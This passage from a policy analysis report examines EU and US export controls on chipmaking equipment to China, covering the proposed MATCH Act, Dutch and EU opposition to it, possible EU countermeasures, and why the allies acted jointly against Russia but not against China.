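In its June 2026 report, the Commission said it had been "actively moving forward" on all four proposals. But the Council had not taken up the proposal for a new forum, and the working party continued to discuss export controls as before.

The Commission tried a broader approach in December 2025. *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), which it issued jointly with the High Representative, recommended that each government appoint a senior national adviser on economic security. The Commission planned to convene these advisers regularly and invited the Council to consider regular discussions at political level. Such meetings could do some of the forum's work, but the advisers would also have to deal with raw materials, foreign investment, cybersecurity and other subjects, and governments do not have to appoint them.

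The Commission did not bring the evaluation forward to early 2025 as promised. In December 2025 it was still announcing the evaluation as a future step, and it launched it only in June 2026, within the period that the Dual-Use Regulation had already set.

The evaluation covers more than the white paper did. According to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, the Commission is examining whether the Regulation has prevented the spread of weapons of mass destruction, protected human rights, and given exporters equal conditions without unnecessary burdens. In its December 2025 plans, the Commission also promised to study how the growing use of unilateral controls affects the single market, and to continue exploring with governments how to adopt European controls on emerging technologies "efficiently". These plans leave open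 the white paper's question about a faster procedure.

A targeted consultation for specialists closed on 11 September 2026, and the public one on 15 October. The Commission acknowledged that changes might be needed to deal with new security threats and reduce the burden on companies, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The Commission would normally propose a revision of the Regulation after the results, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

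### Would the changes have altered the Dutch case?

If the 2025 recommendation had existed in early 2023, it would probably have changed little. The Dutch explained their plans to the Commission and other governments before adopting their list. With the recommendation in place, they might also have circulated a written draft, and a few governments might have prepared matching controls. But the Netherlands had reached its understanding with Washington and Tokyo in January, so any comments from its EU partners would have come after the main deal was made.

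The new way of adding blocked items to Annex I would have made more difference. If all 27 governments had accepted the same commitments in 2023, a German or Belgian exporter of deposition equipment would have needed a licence as well. It would have had little effect on new lithography machines, because ASML exports them from the Netherlands.

Speed would have been a problem. The Dutch controls took effect less than six months after the minister announced them, while the 2025 update entered into force almost 22 months after the white paper. A second attempt might be quicker, since the governments have now settled on a method, but a government under pressure from Washington would probably still adopt a national list first and seek an EU control later.

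A senior forum could have changed the negotiations if it had met before January 2023. With other governments' support, the Dutch might have asked for better terms, such as a promise that the United States would not later apply its own rules to the older machines. But they might also have found little support. Most member states have no comparable toolmaker to protect, and their companies would still have been exposed to Chinese retaliation, so some might have preferred to let the Dutch government make the decision and take the blame.

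Only the fast procedure that the Commission raised as a question could have moved the decision about the list from the Dutch government to the EU. American officials would then have had a reason to negotiate with the Commission and a majority of member governments. But unless the EU also abolished Article 9, the Netherlands could still have acted alone whenever the others refused or took too long.

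Under all four proposals, the Dutch government would still have made its own licensing decisions. China was the largest destination for individual dual-use licences from EU governments in 2024, with €9.6 billion, or 36 per cent of the total by value. The governments refused only 487 exports to all destinations that year, worth €0.2 billion. A Chinese factory may therefore still be able to buy a machine that is on a common list, and a foreign government that wants to stop a particular sale still has to persuade the national authority that issues the licence.

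## Can the US compel its allies to match its chip controls?

The United States could probably stop most European sales of chipmaking equipment to China if it were willing to use its law against allied companies. Almost every modern chipmaking machine contains American parts, or chips made with American tools, that its manufacturer cannot easily replace. Making allied governments adopt the policy as their own would be harder. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give those governments 150 days to match American controls before US rules applied to their firms. The Netherlands lobbied against it for months, with growing support from the rest of the EU. As of 9 December 2026, the bill was not law, and it was uncertain whether Congress would pass it as part of the annual defence act.

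### What Chinese firms could still buy

Chinese chipmakers bought more foreign equipment after the American controls of October 2022 than before them. In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that they had spent $38 billion in 2024 with five large toolmakers, namely the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. This was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and made up nearly two fifths of the five companies' combined sales. The committee mainly blamed gaps between the three countries' rules, not law-breaking by the companies.

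ASML's annual reports show the same surge. China's share of its revenue rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2024. It was still nearly a third in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, puts the expected share for 2026 at roughly 20 per cent. Part of the peak came from old Chinese orders that ASML had been unable to fill until demand elsewhere weakened in 2023. Chinese factories also had good reason to buy before the Dutch restricted another category of machine.

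The existing controls left much of this trade legal. In late 2026 ASML could sell dry DUV machines to China without a Dutch licence, and could apply for a licence to sell immersion machines there. Its engineers could repair and update machines in advanced Chinese factories where American engineers could not work without US permission. European firms could also sell many components to Chinese toolmakers.

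Backfilling, the term American critics often use for this trade, explains only part of it. It can happen in etching, deposition and inspection, where Tokyo Electron or a European company may take an order that an American competitor has to refuse. No American company makes lithography machines comparable to ASML's, so ASML's sales replaced no American ones. They still weakened the American controls, because a factory that cannot print circuit patterns has little use for its other tools. The committee's $38 billion also includes large legal sales by the three American companies, so not all of the growth came from sales they lost.

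### What the bill would require

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has four original sponsors, the Republicans Pete Ricketts and James Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. They introduced it on 13 April. It would put the Commerce and State Departments on a fixed timetable, counted from the day the bill became law:

- At once, they would begin talks with every "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes the equipment in question and is not itself a target.
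- Within 60 days, they would send Congress a list of the equipment and factories to control.
- Within 90 days, they would tell Congress which allies had not adopted matching controls and what "positive incentives" might persuade them.
- Within 150 days, the Commerce Department would issue the American rules, and the two departments would certify whether each ally had matched them.

The bill combines controls on machines with controls on factories. Under its "countrywide controls" on machines, exporters would need a licence to send a listed machine anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to service one there, and officials would refuse applications as a matter of policy. There is an exception for existing factories owned by companies from outside these countries, such as the South Korean memory plants in China.

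The list must include all immersion DUV machines, whatever their age, and certain tools for making vertical connections through stacked chips, etching at very low temperatures and depositing cobalt. Other machines belong on the list if no targeted country can make good enough ones in sufficient numbers. The senators defined "sufficient" as enough to meet 75 per cent of current demand from all the targeted countries. They defined "good enough" as meaning that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to buy the machine as the market leader's product.

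The test is broad enough that officials could, for example, add ASML's dry DUV machines to the list if they found that China could not yet make good ones in large numbers. The bill also fixes the comparison at the date of enactment, so a tool that China learned to make in 2029 would not automatically come off the list.

The controls on factories go further, because they apply to nearly any useful item. They cover every Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, and all the factories of SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, including those that make only older chips. They also cover Chinese toolmakers, so a German laser company could no longer supply a Chinese firm that was trying to build its own lithography machine.

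These rules would cover any item containing American content, however little, or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. The ordinary de minimis threshold of 25 per cent would not exempt a European seller's goods.

One clause may reach further than the sponsors intended. It extends the definition of a controlled factory to companies that have a joint venture, a "collaboration agreement" or a similar arrangement with one of the named Chinese firms. If a French chipmaker had an agreement with Hua Hong to produce some of its chips in China, the French company's own plants would, read literally, count as controlled factories. The ban on exports to "any covered facility" from an ally that has not matched the US controls is not limited to facilities in China. Officials would probably read the clause more narrowly, but the wording does not require it.

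### What happens after 150 days

If the two departments certify that an ally has equivalent controls, its companies stay under their own government's rules. Otherwise, the departments must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay "would materially undermine" US security. The Commerce Department must then claim jurisdiction over the listed machines exported from that country, ban unlisted items for the controlled factories, and refuse licences for servicing there.

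The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy Departments agreed. They would have to show that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and explain how they were preventing China from stockpiling in the meantime. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the first deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the last possible one on 28 August.

The Commerce Department could still lift the American controls on an ally's exports later, once the ally had controls with "the same practical effect". If the ally then weakened its controls, the department would have 60 days to restore the American ones. The Russia Exclusions List offered a similar exemption in return for a promise of similar controls, but here Washington would judge the results and could withdraw the exemption.

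For a Dutch exporter, the difference would look like this if the Netherlands did not match the American controls:

| Transaction | Position in late 2026 | Under the Senate bill after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machine for a Chinese maker of older chips | Dutch licence, judged case by case | US licence, refused as a matter of policy |
| Dry DUV machine for Hua Hong | No Dutch licence needed | Banned |
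| Dry DUV machine for a smaller Chinese chipmaker with no link to the named firms | No Dutch licence needed | Depends on whether US officials list the machine |
| Repair of an immersion machine at SMIC | Dutch engineers may do it | US licence, refused as a matter of policy |
| Machine for an existing South Korean-owned factory in China | Depends on the machine | Exempt from the countrywide controls |

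The table also shows why estimates of ASML's losses vary. A fifth of its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion would be about €6.5 billion, so IO+'s figure of up to $9 billion implies the loss of nearly all its Chinese business. That could happen if officials listed dry machines and interpreted the controls on factories broadly. ASML would lose much less if they kept to the minimum list.

### How the House versions differ

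Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April, eleven days before the Senate bill. The House bill has the same deadline and waiver but is stricter in some details. It covers immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the distinctions between newer and older ASML models that the Dutch and American rules had relied on. It also names ten more Chinese companies as especially important to the Chinese military's technology plans, most of them toolmakers such as NAURA, AMEC and SMEE.

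Later that month Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gave allies more time and US officials more discretion.

| | Senate bill | House bill as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
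| Licences for controlled factories | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| If an ally does not match | US controls after officials certify that diplomacy has failed | US controls on every ally listed as not matching | US controls on every ally listed as not matching |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

The Senate text leaves the executive a little more room, since officials would have to certify that further delay was harmful before extending the controls to an ally. Under both House texts, controls would follow more or less automatically once an ally was on the list. Only the Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement the "best and most sustainable path".

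The substitute puts more emphasis on components. It directs officials to consider light sources, optics, lasers, radio-frequency generators and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. It would also require BIS to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers when the controls took effect, explaining their obligations and the penalties.

### Could ASML ignore an American ban?

ASML would find it very hard to defy such a ban because it makes light sources for its machines in San Diego and needs American staff, software and parts. The bills would let the Commerce Department control a finished Dutch machine directly, or forbid the use of American components in machines for China. The second method would not require the department to claim authority over the whole machine.

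Dutch law would not require ASML to resist an American ban. A Dutch export licence permits a sale but does not oblige anyone to make it, so ASML could obey both governments by not selling. An American ban could therefore work even if the Dutch government objected. The Netherlands would keep its licensing system, but its approvals would no longer determine whether sales to China went ahead.

The US would also face limits, because American chipmakers and the Taiwanese and South Korean factories that serve American customers need ASML's EUV machines. If the US punished ASML severely for a forbidden sale, it could delay its own chip supply. It can therefore credibly threaten ASML's sales to China, but a threat against the company as a whole is much less credible.

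Adopting the policy would raise legal questions for the Dutch government. It could list more machines under Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation and then quietly refuse the licences, which might satisfy the test of "practical effect" without a public ban on China. Servicing is harder to restrict. The Dutch can require licences for exports of listed spare parts and technology, but the EU's rule on technical assistance is tied to military uses and weapons of mass destruction. A wider ban on repairs might therefore need a new Dutch law, and 150 days is a short time to pass one.

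The EU could not meet the American requirements on behalf of its members. The US certification applies to individual countries, and a common entry in Annex I would require exporters to obtain a licence but would not commit member states to refusing licences. Germany, the Netherlands and any other member state that makes the listed equipment would each have to satisfy the US.

### The case for the bill

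The sponsors argue that adversaries are exploiting gaps between allies' rules and that controls on chipmaking equipment are among America's most effective defences. They also want a "level global playing field", because American companies lose sales and service contracts when the US acts alone.

This complaint is reasonable. If Lam has to refuse a Chinese factory and Tokyo Electron does not, the factory may get its machine anyway, while the American company loses money it could have spent on research. Diplomacy had not closed the gap either, since the Dutch had still not banned servicing two years after Washington asked them to. A deadline would give the allies a reason to decide.

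The House substitute goes beyond equal treatment by forbidding the Commerce Secretary to use the waiver in a way that would harm "the technology leadership of United States companies" compared with firms from allied countries. This aim is commercial as well as security-related, which gives some support to the European suspicion that Washington also wants to protect its own industry. The security argument could still be valid, since a control that allied firms can evade is weak as well as unfair.

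American opinion broadly favours strict controls. In a Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December and reported in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents wanted chip trade policy to put preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI first, while 24 per cent preferred to let American firms sell their technology abroad. The results are a poor guide to opinion on the MATCH Act, because the survey asked about American chips and trade policy, not about applying US law to Dutch machines.

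### Would tighter limits help Chinese toolmakers?

ASML argues that China will build its own machines if it cannot buy them. The Dutch parliament warned Congress in a letter in early December that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Fewer sales in China could leave Western toolmakers with less money for research, while a protected home market could give Chinese toolmakers more.

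Chinese toolmakers have grown fast under the controls. NAURA, the largest, doubled its revenue from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from a Shanghai start-up. That December, Reuters reported that the Chinese government was requiring chipmakers to use domestic equipment for at least half of any new capacity. A Chinese factory manager who fears further American controls has a strong reason to try a local tool, even if it is worse, and toolmakers improve their machines when customers use them.

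The growth doesn't prove ASML's claim. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-reliance an official goal well before the 2022 controls. Foreign toolmakers also sold far more to China in 2024 than in 2022, so NAURA was growing while much foreign equipment was still available. This suggests that continued access was not enough to discourage Chinese toolmaking.

Lithography gives the strongest evidence on the other side. China has had no legal access to EUV machines since 2019, and it had no working replacement at the end of 2025. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Former ASML engineers had helped build it, and the laboratory had obtained parts from older ASML machines. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project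 thought 2030 was more realistic. The ban gave China a reason to start such a project, but it will also have given the allies nine to eleven years if those estimates are right.

The prototype's reliance on foreign parts also explains why the bill covers Chinese toolmakers. The sponsors accept that China wants to build its own machines and propose to block its access to the lasers, optics and other components it would need. This could slow China in the fields where it still depends on foreign suppliers. In etching and deposition, where Chinese companies already sell competitive tools, the same ban would mostly bring those companies more customers. The argument about self-reliance is therefore stronger against a broad list of equipment than against controls on lithography.

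In June 2026 ASML denied an allegation that one of its EUV machines had reached China. Even if the allegation were true, the machine would be difficult to run for long without ASML's engineers and spare parts. Chinese factories depend on the same support for the immersion machines they already own, which is why the proposed servicing ban would be so powerful. The ban would also give those factories their most urgent reason yet to learn to maintain the machines themselves.

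### How the Dutch and the EU opposed it

In June 2026, Dutch foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma discussed the bill in Washington with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*. It was the second visit by Dutch cabinet members within a short period, and Sjoerdsma looked mainly irritated after the talks, NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported.

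In the same month the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI that the State Department had launched the previous December. Joining was compatible with opposing the US bill. The Dutch had already restricted many of the same machines and shared much of the American concern about China, but they objected to losing the final decision on their export controls. Joining also gave them a place in an American project while they argued against the bill, though it did not exempt them from it.

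The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 27 November the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Engineers Online's *Amerikaanse chipwet kan doorwerken in ASML-toeleverketen* (2026) noted that limits on parts and servicing could also affect ASML's Dutch suppliers, but the effect on their orders was not yet known.

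Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands when EU trade ministers met on 30 November. Germany has an obvious interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Portugal has no comparable toolmaker, so its support suggests that some governments also objected on principle. Šefčovič afterwards demanded that controls be "agreed, not imposed", which left room for tighter European controls if the Europeans had a say in them.

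The Dutch parliament's letter followed within days. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) noted that it was unusual for the parliament to address another country's legislators so directly. Sjoerdsma then dropped out of a state visit to Qatar with the Dutch king and queen to fly to Washington, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma met spoed naar VS om ASML-exportbeperking* (2026). He planned to discuss the bill there on 9 and 10 December.

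### What countermeasures could the EU take?

The EU has two laws it could use if lobbying failed. The older is the blocking statute of 1996, which the EU adopted in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, makes foreign court judgments based on those laws unenforceable in the EU and lets companies sue for damages. A company that would suffer serious harm by not complying can ask the Commission for permission to comply. The Commission can add laws to the annex, as it did in 2018 when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran.

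If the Commission listed the MATCH Act under the EU's blocking statute, ASML would break European law if it refused a Chinese order because of the American ban, and American law if it accepted. Many European companies left Iran after 2018 despite the statute, because they feared losing access to the American market more than European fines. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed law, it has to prove that it was not. ASML could often point to a commercial reason for refusing an order, but the companies that the statute was supposed to protect would bear most of the legal risk.

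The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets foreign governments rather than European companies. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit this definition because it would impose American controls on Dutch exports unless the Dutch government changed its own. Washington would almost certainly reply that it was only regulating the use of American technology to protect its security.

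The Commission first examines the case, normally within four months. The Council then has about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether there is coercion. The EU tries to negotiate before it retaliates, and its possible responses include tariffs, limits on services and investment, and exclusion from public contracts. The examination and the Council's decision alone could take six months, so to act before the bill's 150-day deadline, the EU would have to begin before the 150 days started.

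The instrument would also need more support than the Dutch had won by early December. The Netherlands and its five backers have about 45 per cent of the EU's population, but a qualified majority requires 15 governments representing 65 per cent. Countries with no toolmakers would have to risk American retaliation over machines they do not sell. The instrument may therefore be more useful as a threat, and may have been especially so while Congress was still deciding what to pass.

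### Where the bill stood on 9 December 2026

Its supporters tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence law that Congress has passed every year for decades. In July China denounced a move to add three export control measures to the bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The MATCH Act appears to have been one of the three. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

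On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, endorsed a group of bills on sales of advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve attaching three of them to the defense bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

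Senators then gave different impressions of the MATCH Act's chances. Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, said Ricketts also had export control legislation "baked into that bill", possibly meaning the MATCH Act. But the Democrat Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad, needed amendment and might be left until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

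On 8 December, House Republicans published the text of the new defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The next day, RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) described two of its provisions. One would limit shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half the volume sold to customers in the United States. The other would require the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies from China, Russia and other countries of concern. The article mentioned no controls on chipmaking equipment, which is consistent with Gallego's warning, but it is too short to establish whether the bill included the MATCH Act.

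The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed the MATCH Act by then, in the defence act or separately, the sponsors will have to introduce it again in the new Congress.

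## Which explanation of the difference holds up best?

The best explanation is that in 2022 European and American governments agreed that Russia was an immediate military danger and that the controls should weaken its army. They have never agreed on how dangerous China is or whether to slow its technological progress. EU law explains why the Netherlands imposed the European restrictions on chipmaking machines, but not why the 27 governments chose not to act together. Europe's trade with China, the concentration of lithography in one country and Washington's decision to announce its rules first all made a joint control less likely, but none seems enough to have prevented one.

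### Are the two cases comparable?

American officials hoped to repeat with China the approach that had worked on Russia. SWP noted that in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called technology controls "a new strategic asset" for the US and its allies. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has argued that Europe should show the value of similar cooperation on AI and China.

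One objection is that sanctions on an aggressor and controls on a technology are different instruments, so nobody should expect governments to adopt them at the same speed. According to Bromley and Brockmann's *A Tale of Two Systems* (2024), sanctions target one party and are meant to change its behaviour, while export controls usually have no time limit, apply to all recipients and serve general policy goals. The Council could also add the 2022 bans to a sanctions law it had adopted in 2014. By contrast, a new technology can take around three years to get onto the Wassenaar list, according to *The power of control*, a 2023 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

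Bromley and Brockmann answer part of this objection themselves, since they find that American restrictions on China increasingly resemble sanctions. BIS wrote its Russia and China rules into the same regulations, and the EU's export ban on Russia also covered some chipmaking equipment. ECFR explains that the EU used sanctions against Russia because its ordinary export controls do not single out countries and rarely go beyond the Wassenaar list. The treaties do not reserve sanctions for countries that have started a war, so the 27 governments could have used them against China too, and the difference between the instruments cannot explain why they did not.

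The objection still shows that Russia was the unusual case. Bromley and Brockmann describe similar difficulties over surveillance technology. The Trade and Technology Council had a working group on its misuse, but the subject dropped off the agenda. The US, Australia, Denmark and Norway started a separate initiative at a summit of democracies in 2021. Hungary, which was not invited, reportedly blocked a common EU position at the summit. Twelve member states eventually signed the initiative's voluntary code of conduct individually. Slow cooperation through national governments is therefore not limited to chips or China, and a good explanation also has to account for the sudden unity on Russia.

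### Did the allies see the same threat?

*Searching for economic security in an age of confrontation* (2022), from the Brussels think tank EPC, called Russia the "immediate threat-in-chief" and China the "implicit adversary". On this view, governments decide quickly and accept heavy losses when they fear an attack, but argue about costs when the danger is distant. Calcara and Schott (2025), in a policy brief for the Brussels research centre CSDS, also found that European governments treated Russia as an "exceptional" case and were reluctant to use the same tools elsewhere.

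The Trade and Technology Council is a good test because its structure stayed the same while the threat changed. EPC wrote that the US had originally seen the council as a way to contain China. Yet the two sides mentioned Russia 56 times in their May 2022 statement, by Schneider-Petsinger's count. That December they mentioned Russia ten times and China twice. The war may have crowded out work on China in 2022, but it is a poor explanation for why the council's ministers still announced no joint chip control when they met again in 2024.

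European public opinion also fits this explanation. In 2023 CEPA reported that the populations of all but four member states saw China as an "ally" or a "necessary partner". A minister who wanted to give up sales to China would have had to persuade voters of a danger that most did not see.

Two earlier cases complicate this explanation. Russia's occupation of Crimea in 2014 led only to narrow controls on military buyers and oil technology, so an attack on a neighbour was not enough. During the Cold War, the Western allies jointly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which lasted until 1994. They did so for decades without a Soviet attack on any of them, although SWP notes that some countries continually found ways around the rules. An invasion therefore does not seem necessary for joint controls, but a shared view that the other side is a military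 threat does. The 2022 invasion explains the speed and breadth of the measures.

### Did they want the same thing from the controls?

The aim of the Russia controls was easy to share, because every European government could support keeping parts out of missiles. The American aim on China was broader. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, as saying of China and AI in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up".

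ECFR found that the EU had never formally adopted technological leadership over China as a goal. The EU wanted to limit its rivals' military build-up "but not limit their economic fortunes". *Silicon Curtain*, a study from ETH Zurich, also warned that allies' interests regarding China did not fully match Washington's.

If this disagreement matters, the allies should agree more easily on items with a clear military use than on measures that mainly hold back Chinese industry, and that is roughly what happened. In 2025 all 27 EU governments accepted controls, many of which the US already had, on quantum computers and advanced chips. These controls require a licence, so each government can still approve civilian sales. The hardest disputes with Washington have been over older lithography machines and repairs. The Dutch resisted a ban on servicing partly because they doubted that further separation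 from China was wise, according to Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls*.

ECFR suspected a commercial motive behind the October 2022 US rules because they covered factories making ordinary memory chips, which it thought had no clear link to AI or modern weapons. This argument has since become weaker for DRAM, because AI chips now depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM. A factory that makes good DRAM is therefore closer to producing the memory AI chips need.

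The Dutch framework of 2020 included technological leadership among its aims, so at least one European government shared some of Washington's economic concerns. Europe's aims were therefore not purely military. But the Dutch government could want to keep a Dutch lead without supporting the American policy, because ASML pays for its research partly from sales to China.

The disagreement over aims is probably in large part a disagreement over the threat. A government that expects to fight China will see even a Chinese phone chip factory as a military asset, while one that expects to trade with China will see the same factory as a customer.

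### How much did Europe have to lose?

In 2021 the EU's goods trade with China was almost three times as large as its goods trade with Russia. The EU exported about €220 billion to China and about €90 billion to Russia. It imported about €470 billion from China and about €160 billion from Russia, much of the latter energy. More than half of the EU's trade with China is in electronics, machinery and transport equipment, according to Calcara and Schott. They think fear of Chinese reprisals keeps European governments from following Washington too closely.

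Bauer and Pandya make the economic case in *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, written for the free-trade think tank ECIPE. They argue that broad American controls burden European companies that rely on China, invite retaliation and encourage manufacturers to replace American parts. They cite ASML, whose second-largest market in 2023 was China (after Taiwan), and China's restrictions on gallium and germanium.

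Trade does not explain the difference, because the more exposed partner has not always been the more reluctant one. The EU exported far more than ten times as much to Russia as the US did, yet it adopted its bans a day after Washington and has since gone further on oil and on listing companies. The US also has a lot to lose in China, but it imposed its controls anyway. Calcara and Schott put the American and European trade deficits with China in the same range, $275 billion to $300 billion a year. Bauer and Pandya cite a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that American companies would lose $83 billion a year if their chip sales to China fell to zero.

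Within Europe, the Netherlands had the most to lose from controls on lithography and was the first to adopt them. It limited its losses by exempting older machines, and ASML expected no material effect on its finances. Trade seems to have influenced the scope of the Dutch controls more than the decision to adopt them.

In 2026, too, the EU was willing to risk Chinese retaliation to weaken Russia's army. After its 20th package of Russia sanctions hit Chinese companies in April, China put seven European entities on its export control list within 24 hours, according to Brussels Signal's *EU tries to extend Russian sanctions to Chinese companies, China punches back* (2026). Three months later, the 27 EU governments agreed on another package that affected firms from mainland China and Hong Kong.

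That evidence is limited because restricting some Chinese firms is much less costly than cutting off a whole category of machines, and China could respond with much worse than a few listings. The Nexperia dispute showed how quickly a shortage of cheap chips could threaten car factories, and Lawfare described it as a sign of how China could exploit Western dependencies. Countries with no toolmaker to protect, such as Portugal and Poland, still have companies that need Chinese parts.

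Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the US should acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of its controls. This might win over governments that share US aims but object to the costs, though it would do less to persuade those that do not want to slow China down.

### Was EU law the obstacle?

In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (2025), Bradford, Li and Waxman argue that the usual focus on threats and power leaves out constitutions, laws and relations between government and business. They expect the US to favour executive-led export controls, and the EU to rely largely on national measures while trying to build a common policy. CEPA also treats the difference in governance as a key obstacle.

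This explanation fits the form of the European response well, from the Dutch list to the Commission's attempts to turn national controls into common ones. It also explains why American officials who wanted a decision on lithography went to The Hague.

But the same division of powers applied in 2022. Bromley and Brockmann describe the Global Export Control Coalition, a group of 39 states, as the main vehicle for coordinating the Russia controls. All 27 EU member states belong to it, but the EU as a body does not. The EU still adopted sanctions on Russia, even though they required unanimity.

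The governments did not need unanimity to restrict chip exports individually, either. ECFR pointed out in 2023 that the Dual-Use Regulation already let member states adopt measures similar to the American ones. The Dutch used that power, while most other governments did not.

The law limited the Commission and made a common control harder, but member states are partly responsible for those limits. They kept control of the policy when they revised the regulation in 2021, and many opposed a bigger role for the Commission after its white paper. Bromley and Brockmann cite Sweden and the Netherlands for this view.

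### Why did Washington go to The Hague, and why did it act first?

The controls on Russia covered thousands of products that companies throughout Europe could supply, so a single missing country would have left a gap. Controlling lithography machines required far fewer governments to cooperate. The world relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML to make roughly 90 per cent of its chips, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025) from the EU Institute for Security Studies. Once the Dutch and Japanese had agreed, Washington had much of what it wanted, and a slow negotiation with the other 26 EU members offered little more.

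This explains the American choice of partner better than it explains Europe's failure to agree. If only one country made the machines, the others could have supported a common control at little direct cost to their own industries. Some of the technology also came from outside the Netherlands. ECFR warned in 2023 that the Dutch list would not stop Zeiss and Trumpf from selling China the optics and lasers for such machines. A common control would have helped close that gap, but the governments did not adopt one then.

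Other analysts blame Washington's behavior. SWP contrasted the coalition on Russia with the chip rules of October 2022, which the US issued without its allies' explicit consent. It warned that overt threats could make allies withhold cooperation elsewhere or quietly tolerate evasion by their companies. CEPA advised the US to offer its partners incentives instead of coercing them.

The US decided to act alone partly because of the disagreement. CSIS analysts Allen and Benson gave two reasons for the decision in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an article reposted by 6do. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could before new controls arrived, and the US wanted to show that it would bear the costs it asked of others. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in GZERO Media (2023) that the US was also not sure its allies would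 join. Taking a long time to draft joint controls would have given China more time to stockpile, with no certainty of a result.

Acting first did not prevent the US from reaching an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, the governments that mattered most, less than four months after the October rules. An exemption for partners cannot explain the different outcomes either, since Washington offered one in both cases. The exemption's terms may have mattered, though, because most EU members did not have to promise controls of their own to get the one for chipmaking tools.

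The best evidence that American behaviour matters is that five governments and the Commission publicly supported the Netherlands against the MATCH Act in 2026, although the EU had never taken a common position on the Dutch controls. The Dutch saw the bill as an infringement on their strategic autonomy, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*. But governments give up much less by stating support than by banning exports, so this does not show that the same governments would have accepted a control on China if the US had asked politely.

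### Which conditions were necessary?

A condition was necessary if the broad joint ban on Russia would probably not have happened without it. Comparing Russia and China alone cannot show which conditions were necessary, because the threat, the trade at stake and American diplomacy all differed between the two cases. The two older cases help to separate the effects of these factors.

| Case | Shared view of a grave military threat | Trade at stake for Europe | How the allies proceeded | Result |
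|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc, Cold War | Yes | Small | Agreed controls together | Joint controls for decades, with evasion |
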